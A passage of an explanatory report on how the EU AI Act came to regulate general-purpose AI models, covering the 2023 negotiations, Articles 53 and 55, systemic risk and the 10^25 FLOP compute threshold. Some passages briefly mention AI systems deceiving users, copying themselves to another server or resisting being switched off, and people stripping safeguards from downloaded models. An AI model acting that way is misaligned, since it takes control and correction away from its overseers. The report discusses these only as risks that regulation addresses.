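| Cost | The developer pays to test the model and can spread the cost over all its customers. The firm pays to test the tool. | The firm pays to test the tool, and also to discover faults in the model that the card does not mention. |

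The three governments wanted the model card to state the model's intended use. A developer could therefore have met its duty by writing that nobody should use the model for medical purposes, and a firm that used it for them anyway would have done so at its own risk. The April brief had expressed concern about this kind of disclaimer. Under Article 28b, the disclaimer would not have helped the developer much, because the developer's duties applied however the model was eventually used.

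Before the talks broke down, the negotiators had been discussing a compromise. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), a provider would have had to name the high-risk areas where its model might be used and give downstream companies the information they needed to comply with the Act. A developer that hoped to sell to hospital suppliers, for example, would have had to prepare that information for them.

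But none of these rules would have guaranteed a correct dose. In 2023 no developer knew how to stop a language model from making things up, and Article 28b allowed developers to document the risks they could not remove. The firm would probably have received a warning and some test results. According to the Future of Life Institute, the documentation required by the Parliament's text included the model's limitations, foreseeable risks and performance on benchmarks. With this information, the firm might have chosen another model or programmed its tool to leave a blank wherever the notes give no dose, rather than risk learning about the problem from the hospital.

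Courts decide the patient's compensation under liability law, not the AI Act. Verfassungsblog therefore went too far in claiming that the three-country proposal would shift all compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to the users of their models. The firm has to pay for the safety of its own tool either way, and a developer can pass its testing costs on in the price. The difference is who has to look for the model's faults, and the firm is badly equipped to do that. Better documentation would also help a court work out who knew about the fault and when.

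### Whether companies would follow a code

The Le Monde group expected the governments' code of conduct to be voluntary and thought it very uncertain whether companies would follow it. The Future of Life Institute noted that X, formerly Twitter, had recently left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation and that the Commission could do nothing to stop it. Companies that stay in a code can still interpret it selectively and follow only the parts they like.

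The precedent does not fit perfectly, since the three governments called their self-regulation mandatory. Of these groups, only the AI4People Institute addressed that word. Floridi and his co-signatories thought even mandatory codes are often ineffective, because companies may put profit before safety when they regulate themselves. They asked who would monitor the codes, and with what degree of accountability. The governance body in the non-paper was a partial answer, but it came without fines.

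They also argued, as the other appeals did not, that a weak code would give a competitive advantage to companies that take risks. If one developer spends six months on safety tests and its rival spends none, the rival gets to market first and, under a code without penalties, loses at most some reputation. The careful company may then cut its tests too. This is a better argument against self-regulation than the suspicion that companies are greedy, because it also applies to well-meaning ones. Their fear that every company or sector would write different rules was less convincing, because the governments wanted the codes to build on common G7 principles.

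One of the letters in The Innovator objected that even a single unsafe model could endanger the public, so it is not enough for most companies to behave well. How much this matters depends on the harm. A code on energy use still achieves most of its purpose if one developer in ten ignores it, but if one in ten releases a model that helps people make a pathogen, compliance by the other nine does not protect the public from that model.

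The institute also criticized the model cards. Researchers at Google had introduced them in 2019 and many developers already published them, so a legal duty to publish them would have changed little. Developers fill in the cards themselves, with no outside check. That criticism was mostly fair, although a legal duty would at least have given a public body a reason to look at the cards.

Several of these groups feared that Europe would lose its lead in regulation to the United States. On 30 October, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that, according to Verfassungsblog, obliged developers of foundation models to notify the federal government of all their red-team safety tests. This was an effective comparison to make to the French and German governments, which worried about falling behind the United States. They could hardly argue that any binding duty would put Europe at a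 disadvantage when the United States had just imposed one.

The specialists' remaining argument, made in Le Monde, was that European developers who complied with the Act would gain the equivalent of a "label of trust", a commercial advantage in Europe and abroad. They offered no evidence for this prediction, and it could easily be wrong, since a customer such as a hospital may care more about price or about what the model can do. But the three governments seem to have believed something similar. They worried that tiers would make customers lose trust in European providers, which makes sense only if customers value compliance.

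The Le Monde group's uniform rules would have addressed this worry. It is more of a problem for supporters of the Spanish plan, because a small European developer below the upper tier's threshold would avoid the strict duties but also miss out on the label that came with them. Letting smaller companies opt in could solve this, but the researchers did not suggest it in Le Monde.

### Loss of control in the appeals

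A month earlier, in the paper of 24 October, Bengio had warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. The Le Monde article, which he signed, does not mention this risk. The specialists warned of a "tsunami" of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents, with effects that could go as far as threatening democracy. The closest they came to the October warning was to mention that models can carry out "unwanted actions", which need not mean a loss of control, since a user can still switch off a model that deletes the wrong file.

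The AI4People Institute listed privacy violations, bias, discrimination and threats to national security. The Future of Life Institute's appeal is more surprising. The institute works on extreme risks, and its open letter of March had asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but in November it wrote mainly about people who might use a model to obtain instructions for malware, weapons or pathogens. It also wrote that no other product can "autonomously deceive users", which concerns something the model does by itself.

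The Innovator's excerpts from the two open letters are harder to classify. The signatories wrote of systemic risks that are "not yet fully understood" and of a threat to the safety of millions of people. Both people who fear losing control of AI and people concerned only with faulty software could have signed these statements. Marcus feared that a failed negotiation would leave people unprotected against misinformation, cybercrime, new bioweapons and bias. In a remark quoted by The Innovator, he also listed runaway AI, but added "if it's really a thing".

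The one clear exception was *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the think tank International Center for Future Generations. It warned that foundation models could soon pose a serious risk of misuse "and perhaps even loss of control", and reported calls for political leaders to prepare for systems that outsmart people. It also cited OpenAI's recent dismissal and rehiring of key figures within days as a sign of how fragile such companies' governance was. It described Article 28b as a tiered approach, although the Parliament's article applied to all foundation models.

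There are at least two plausible reasons for this restraint. First, the appeals brought together people who disagreed about the future of AI, and a joint text tends to contain only what everyone can accept. Second, the AI Act was a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and European elections were due the following June, so a minister was more likely to act on disinformation than on a system that did not yet exist. Bengio had not changed his mind about the danger.

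The choice had a drawback, though. The governments claimed that the risks lie in the uses of AI, and the best available reply was the danger of a system that acts against its users' wishes. The researchers hardly used this argument in November. Their demands were also milder than those of October. The Le Monde group did not ask for licences or for the power to halt a model's development. Its closest demand to October's was for independent tests before release, but a developer could have met it with tests for bias and false statements, without checking whether its model could copy itself to another server or resist being switched off.

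## What the December 2023 agreement put into law

Negotiators parted without a result on 27 November, but there was still room for compromise on foundation models. According to Agence Europe, the Parliament's team would accept a code of conduct if it came with binding duties. All developers would have to give technical information to the companies that build on their models, and developers of models with systemic risks would also face binding rules on evaluation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact. In a discussion paper a few days earlier, the Parliament had argued that an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems" (quoted in Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, 2023).

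Spain told the Parliament's team on 27 November that it would not go beyond codes of conduct. But the plan it sent to the other governments' ambassadors the next day, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), went further. Every provider of a GPAI model would have to evaluate the model, document it, inform downstream companies, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data and mark AI-generated output. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attacks. They could show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission had approved.

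Spain may have been bargaining on 27 November, or it may have thought that duties companies fulfil through a code do not go beyond a code. It was certainly trying to reassure the governments. It told them the plan contained "only very limited obligations", and it intended to add a reference to model cards, the documents France, Germany and Italy had proposed.

The ambassadors gave Spain revised negotiating mandates on 29 November and 1 December. Belgium, which took over the presidency in January, summarised the talks for the ambassadors in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). According to this summary, the Council's mandate set the compute threshold for systemic risk at 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in Spain's plan. This suggests the governments had accepted some binding duties for model developers before the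 last trilogue began, whether or not France, Germany and Italy still objected to them.

That trilogue started at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. The negotiators settled the rules for foundation models in the first 22 hours, took a break on Thursday and finished shortly before midnight on Friday. Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament's approach to foundation models "seems to have prevailed". On Friday the Council got more of what it wanted, including exceptions that let the police use real-time facial recognition in certain cases.

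The Parliament got more than the joint non-paper would have given it. Compared with Spain's plan of 28 November, it gained some things and lost others. The threshold fell to 10^25 FLOP, although the Parliament had wanted it even lower, and the most capable models now had to undergo adversarial testing. Spain's plan had let companies that ignored the code point to other "self- or co-regulatory instruments", which the final text doesn't mention. But Spain had wanted every provider to evaluate its models, and the final text requires this only for models with systemic risk.

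Officials finished the wording in January 2024. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to European Sources Online.

### Duties for every GPAI model

Article 53 of the text that the Council of the European Union adopted applies to all providers of GPAI models. They have to:

- keep technical documentation up to date, including how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
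- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting authors who have refused to let others mine their works for data;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

The firm with the discharge letters can therefore expect to learn about any weaknesses the developer has found, such as the model inventing doses. But Article 53 does not name any test the developer must carry out and, unlike the Parliament's Article 28b, does not require the developer to reduce the risk.

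For ordinary models, the law is closer in content to the model card proposed by the three governments than to Article 28b. The main differences from the model card are that authorities can demand the documentation, providers also have copyright duties, and a provider who refuses to comply can be fined.

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker called these minimum standards "extremely weak" a few days after the deal, in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). He wanted every developer to secure its model against attacks and test whether it produces illegal content. He also cited an estimate that complying with stricter rules would cost about 1 per cent of the development budget for models such as the original ChatGPT. If that is roughly right, the governments overestimated the burden on companies like Mistral. The estimate is less relevant to developers of much smaller models,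 for whom the same paperwork would take up a larger share of the budget.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to these duties.

### Exceptions for open-source models

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not need to prepare the documentation for authorities or for downstream companies. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, and let anyone use, modify and distribute the model. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, because publishing a model doesn't reveal what it was trained on. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, developers who charge for the model or for technical support cannot use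 the exception.

These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers have the full set of duties even if they give the model away. Open Future, a group that supports open-source development, had proposed roughly this arrangement in July 2023 with LAION, Hugging Face, GitHub and others. They wanted basic transparency for everyone and heavier duties for commercial models in wide use.

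Two days after the deal, Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B for anyone to download. Hacker thought the release exposed a gap. People who download a model can remove its safeguards quite easily, sometimes by accident, and the developer can no longer see what they do with it. He proposed banning the full release of models well below the Act's threshold, at least until developers learned to build in safeguards that last. In exchange, vetted researchers would get access to companies' closed models. The Act does not ban the full release of any model, though it acknowledges the problem. According to another recital, providers should contact the AI Office early because compliance measures may be harder to apply once an open-source model is out.

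### Duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 sets stricter duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by a presumption based on training compute. These providers have four duties in addition to those in Article 53.

The first requirement is that providers evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. A recital adds that this should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market. The Act prescribes no particular test, so it avoids the fixed checklist that the researchers had warned about in April 2023. But it assumes that good protocols exist or soon will, which the scientists' October paper had denied for advanced autonomous systems.

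Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from a model's development. Spain's plan had mentioned only risks from a model's release and use. The change matters for dangers that could arise while a company is still training or testing a model internally. But it fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of a GPAI model, which excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

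Serious incidents must be documented and reported to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The definition does not cover near misses.

Providers must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The recitals mention theft of the model, accidental leaks, and attempts to bypass its safety measures.

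Providers carry out this work themselves and don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. In October the scientists had asked for regulators to have access before deployment and the power to license the most dangerous systems, but Article 55 includes neither.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under the legal definition in Article 3, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they can foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies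 build on the models.

The definition does not settle whether the invented dose of blood thinner counts as a systemic risk. One wrong letter in one hospital clearly does not. If several hundred medical products in Europe depend on the same model and all occasionally invent doses, the harm affects public health and spreads through the products. But weaker models invent facts too, probably more often, so a lawyer for the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

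The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. In October, the scientists had asked for standards that depend on dangerous capabilities. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after competitors overtake it, but it may no longer meet the Act's definition. The Commission can deal with such cases by designating individual models.

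Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act turns a lack of knowledge into a legal category. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk means that the failure of one part can bring down the whole system, and regulators can study past cases such as the 2008 crisis. The harms of GPAI models are more speculative, and many depend on how people use the models. Carey cites EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets as a warning about laws that rest on unsettled science. The rules were meant to let small fish escape, but experts later doubted that taking the large fish instead was wise, because it weakened the genetic stock.

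According to Carey, companies will fill the gap. Because they know their models best and help write the code of practice, they may steer it towards risks that engineers can measure. As evidence, Carey cites a draft of the code that listed risks to fundamental rights for possible consideration, separately from the risks that every provider had to assess.

Carey also sees a gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems. The firm that sells the discharge-letter tool has few duties unless the tool counts as high-risk, even if the model inside it carries a systemic risk and the harm appears only in the hospital. This criticism is only partly right, because Article 55 also requires the model's provider to assess risks from the model's use. But a provider with thousands of customers will not know what each has connected the model to.

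The criticism that the definition is vague is harder to answer. A recital lists examples, from major accidents and help with weapons to disinformation and problems of human control, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and impose no duties. The legislators could have written a closed list into Article 3, which would have given companies more certainty but left out any danger that nobody had thought of in 2023. The stricter tier was meant to cover models that their own developers do not fully understand, so an open definition was probably the better choice. But it makes the code far more important than such codes usually are, because the code has to establish what the definition means in practice.

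### How the law uses a code of practice

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice. It may invite model providers and national authorities to help write them, while academics, civil society groups, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process". A code should cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, identify the types and sources of systemic risk, and set out how providers should assess and manage those risks in proportion to their severity and likelihood. According to *Article 56 codes of practice*, the AI Office and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, must publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

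Companies don't have to sign the code of practice. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties, until a European technical standard replaces the code. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. If no adequate code is ready in time, the Commission can write common rules itself.

The three governments had also wanted codes, and the Act includes them, but it changes what happens to a company that breaks one. Suppose a developer signs the code, finds its security tests too expensive and drops out. Under the non-paper, it would at first have risked only bad publicity. Under the Act, it loses a convenient way to prove that it complies, and Article 55 still obliges it to test the model and protect it from attack. This largely answers the Future of Life Institute's worry that companies could simply leave a code.

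The governments' wish for a trial period had some effect. According to Belgium's summary, the Commission cannot fine GPAI providers during the first year the rules apply, and providers of models already on the market get two extra years to comply. Spain's plan would have gone further towards the industry's wishes by presuming that companies comply if they follow an approved code. The final text grants that presumption only to companies that comply with a European standard.

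### What the November appeals obtained

The researchers had asked for different laws, so no agreement could have satisfied all of them.

| Demand in November 2023 | Who made it | What the law contains |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for model developers, not only self-regulation | All the appeals | Articles 53 and 55, with fines |
| The Parliament's rules for every foundation model | The specialists in Le Monde; AI4People | Mostly dropped. Only documentation and copyright duties apply to every GPAI model, with exceptions for open source |
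| Strict rules for the most powerful models only | Privitera, Marcus and supporters of the Spanish plan | Article 55 |
| Independent tests before release and regularly afterwards | The specialists in Le Monde | Dropped as a general duty. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, with internal or independent external testers "as appropriate" |
| Documentation of a model's limitations for companies that build on it | Future of Life Institute | Article 53, with an exception for open-source models without systemic risk |
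| The same rules for developers of any nationality | The specialists in Le Monde | Adopted. Most developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there |

Along with independent testing, the agreement dropped other requirements in Article 28b. Providers of ordinary models do not have to reduce foreseeable risks, examine their datasets for bias or reach appropriate levels of predictability and interpretability. For all models, the agreement dropped the corrigibility requirement, which was the part of the Parliament's text closest to the scientists' worry about control.

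The supporters of the tiered approach got much more of what they asked for than the group that appealed in Le Monde, although Bengio was associated with both. But Spain had proposed the tiers before either group made its appeal. The negotiators did not accept regular testing by independent experts, the demand that would have been easiest to trace to the scientists.

### Did the scientists change the outcome?

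The negotiators' comments are little help in judging the scientists' influence. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's co-rapporteur, thanked the "resilience of the European Parliament" for the result. Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who led the talks for the Council, called it a historical achievement. Neither mentioned the scientists in the remarks that Agence Europe quoted, but this is weak evidence against their influence, because politicians who have just finished 37 hours of negotiations tend to praise their own institutions.

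The Parliament had more power over the outcome than anyone who wrote a letter. It had voted for binding rules in June, it walked out of the talks in November, and it could refuse to pass the Act. In its late November paper, it demanded duties for models with systemic risk that included testing by the developer, red-teaming and cybersecurity, all of which are in Article 55. Spain had a strong interest in reaching an agreement before its presidency ended on 31 December, and it found a compromise that combined the Parliament's binding duties with the governments' codes. The European elections in June 2024 also gave everyone a reason not to start again.

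Civil society groups were pressing for the same thing. On 27 November, the day the article in Le Monde appeared, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged France, Germany and Italy to stop delaying the law. Open Future wrote that "key elements" of its July proposal were included in the Spanish plan. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the Act, had said that "Big Tech and AI startup Mistral do not represent the public interest".

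The text borrows more clearly from the American executive order of 30 October. Spain's plan used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and repeated its definition of a floating-point operation almost word for word. That definition is still in the Act. The researchers' appeals had used the order to try to persuade governments to accept binding rules. These similarities show that the drafters had read the order, but not that it persuaded any government.

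The best-known appeals appeared between 26 and 29 November, and the deal followed within two weeks. This timing does not show that the letters changed Olaf Scholz's mind, or even that anyone in the German government read them. Judging by timing alone, one could also credit the technology industry, since six associations wrote to the negotiators on 27 November to ask for "a process of co-regulation", and a code of practice backed by law is a form of co-regulation.

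If the scientists made a difference, it was most likely by influencing the French, German and Italian governments in the last days of November, when those governments moved from rejecting binding rules to giving Spain a mandate that seems to have included them. Several of the letters were addressed to those governments, and the scientists' standing may have made it more embarrassing to hold out. A minister's or adviser's account of why they gave way would be much better evidence than the timing. The scientists' influence on the details of the law is easier to judge, because the tiers, the duties in Article 55 and the code can all be traced more closely to Spain's plans and the Parliament's demands than to the November appeals.

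## How the 10^25 FLOP presumption works

If training a GPAI model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or ten trillion trillion, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and treats it as a model with systemic risk. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. This threshold usually determines whether a provider has the duties in Article 55.

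The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, gives two routes into the stricter tier. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators would establish with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The presumption uses compute as a shortcut for the first test. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release. The advantage of compute is that a company can estimate it before there is a model to test.

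### Notifying the Commission

Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Providers usually know beforehand, because training runs of this size are planned in advance. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must still track their compute, even after release, because the provider's later training counts towards the same model. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

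In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated that developers can be sure a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before its final training run begins. The Commission should therefore often hear about a model before it exists, which is close to the scientists' demand that companies register frontier systems still in development. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method, but Erben and colleagues warned that information from this stage may be of limited use for assessing risk because the model has not been trained yet.

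### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

A provider's most promising argument against the presumption is probably that its model isn't among the most advanced. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and it turns out to be mediocre. The company could submit benchmark scores well below those of the leading models, or forecasts of the scores if training is still under way. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so this argument would be harder to make at 10^26 FLOP. A provider can instead accept that its model is highly capable and argue that it still poses no systemic risk, but it can't rely on its safeguards to show this. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards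 still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider manages it.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

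### Designating models below the line

The Commission can also designate models individually, which can put a model trained with less compute in the stricter tier. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's level of autonomy, and the tools it has access to. For models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

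A provider whose model the Commission has designated in this way can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, and again six months after each refusal, if it has new reasons. Article 52 has no such procedure for a model that crossed the compute threshold and later fell behind its competitors.

The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if the provider failed to notify the Commission. The duties then apply retroactively, and the provider risks a fine.

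### Changing the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms or hardware become more efficient, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which change details of a law without a new legislative procedure. Article 51 doesn't specify whether the figure should go up or down, and researchers disagree about that.

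### Estimating a model's compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If the developer trains on the same text several times, each repetition counts toward D.

The factor of 6 comes from the two steps of training. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four.

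| Model | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens) | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | About 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the line |
| A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | About 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the line |
| A mixture-of-experts model with 49 billion active parameters | 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) | Reaches the line at about 34 trillion tokens |

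The guidelines give the formula with the total number of parameters, but only for dense models, which use all of them for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of the network is divided into subnetworks, and only some of these process each token. Erben and colleagues explain that the formula therefore has to use the number of active parameters for these models. A developer can thus build a model with a very large number of parameters and still stay below 10^25 FLOP.

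The formula omits most of the computation in the attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another. This computation grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which differed from the simple estimate by about 6 per cent. Meta trained that model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and the gap would be larger for a model trained mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens. Even a 6 per cent gap can matter for a model just below the threshold. The formula also omits the compute used to generate training data, and the guidelines count some of that compute.

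Providers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At half that speed, such a cluster passes 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, while the largest training runs usually last two to four months.

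The guidelines allow either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### Which compute counts

Under Recital 111, training compute includes the computation used in all activities before deployment that are meant to make a model more capable, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning and other later training improve its skills and behaviour.

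Training after pre-training can account for a considerable share of a model's total compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that share at about 20 per cent for DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. If the share were the same for the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, its total would rise to about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the 10^25 threshold.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the provider has to count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for material it discarded. A company that generates 100 answers to a maths problem and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. This rule may be hard to enforce because, as Erben and colleagues pointed out, it is difficult to tell from a dataset whether it contains synthetic data and which model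 produced it.

Under the guidelines, a developer that combines the parameters of several models also adds up their compute. If it merges five models that each took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the merged model counts as 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues had recommended counting only the largest of the combined models, which would have kept the merged model below the threshold.

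Providers can leave out the compute they use for:

- safety tests and other evaluations that don't improve the model;
- research experiments that only teach the staff something;
- synthetic data that anyone can access;
- auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training;
- the larger "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

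The first exclusion is sensible, since otherwise a developer just below the line would have a reason to test less. The exclusion for distillation is more awkward, because a developer can use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model and then distil it into a much smaller one that stays below the line, even if the smaller model has learned many of the parent's skills. The developer has to count the compute the parent uses to generate private training data for the smaller model, but this is usually far less than the compute used to train the parent. The Commission could still designate the smaller model.

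### The 10^23 indicator and the one-third rule

The Act doesn't set a compute threshold for ordinary GPAI models, so the guidelines give an indicator. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is a hundredth of the one for the systemic-risk presumption, and roughly the compute developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

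Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission's consultation draft suggested 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its reference models were unrepresentative because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The 10^23 FLOP indicator doesn't apply if a model's actual abilities contradict it. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, but an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took less than 10^23.

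Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider of the new version, as a rule of thumb, if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other GPAI model.

If the discharge-letter firm downloads the 70-billion-parameter model from the table and trains it on a billion tokens of hospital letters, the training takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The threshold, a third of the original compute, is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five thousand times as much, and the firm would need about 5 trillion tokens of letters to reach it. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says it set the rule mainly for future ones.

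A company that passes this mark only has to document its own changes and new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. If it does, the Act presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company has to notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties.

A company can add enough compute to take a model past 10^25 FLOP without reaching the one-third threshold. For example, if it adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is above 10^25, but the company has used less than a third of the original compute and so would not normally become the model's provider.

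### Models and companies above the line

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of GPAI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that tracks AI training compute, lists 33 models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. The newest models on its list are from mid-2025, so the number today is almost certainly higher.

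The 33 models come from twelve developers. Seven are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), one is Saudi (Aramco) and one is European (Mistral). Mistral was one of the most vocal opponents of rules for models in 2023. Epoch puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and its successor at 2.1 × 10^25. The largest figure is 4.6 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok-3. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* still attributed models with systemic risk to "a handful of companies".

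Many of these figures are rough, because developers often don't publish how much compute they used. Epoch considers only nine of the 33 estimates highly precise and calls ten of them speculative. When it lacks training details, it often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, though it can't rule out that they exceed it.

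Some models on Epoch's list may also not be subject to the Act's duties, which apply only to models that a provider places on the EU market. Meta was still training one of the listed models, Llama 4 Behemoth, when Epoch made its estimate. Inflection reported exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which is enough for Epoch's list, but the Act's presumption applies only above 10^25.

The number of models covered by the presumption will probably grow quickly if the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

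## Scientists' arguments for and against the compute threshold

A forecast of up to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP may be a reason to move the threshold, depending on what the threshold is for. Training compute is a crude guide to which models are dangerous, and the researchers who defend its use admit this. They want to use it only to identify which models regulators and developers should examine more closely.

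### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is currently the best measure for this first selection. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Pistillo and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion in a law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, where they describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

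Their case starts from scaling laws, the observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and its errors. As developers use more compute, data and parameters, a language model gets steadily better at predicting text it has not seen. Its practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. OpenAI's early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, but at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP their scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. Pistillo and colleagues reply that whether an answer is right or wrong is often what matters, just as it matters whether a self-driving car crashes, not how narrowly it avoids crashing.

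These jumps are a good reason to examine every unusually large model, since its developer may not know what it can do, but they don't suggest that anything in particular happens at 10^25 FLOP.

A compute figure is available before there is a model to test. It is also easy to check, because the company that rents out the chips can confirm it without learning the developer's trade secrets.

A developer can stay under the threshold by training less, but the model will usually be weaker. The threshold also does not affect most small developers. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A university with a thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

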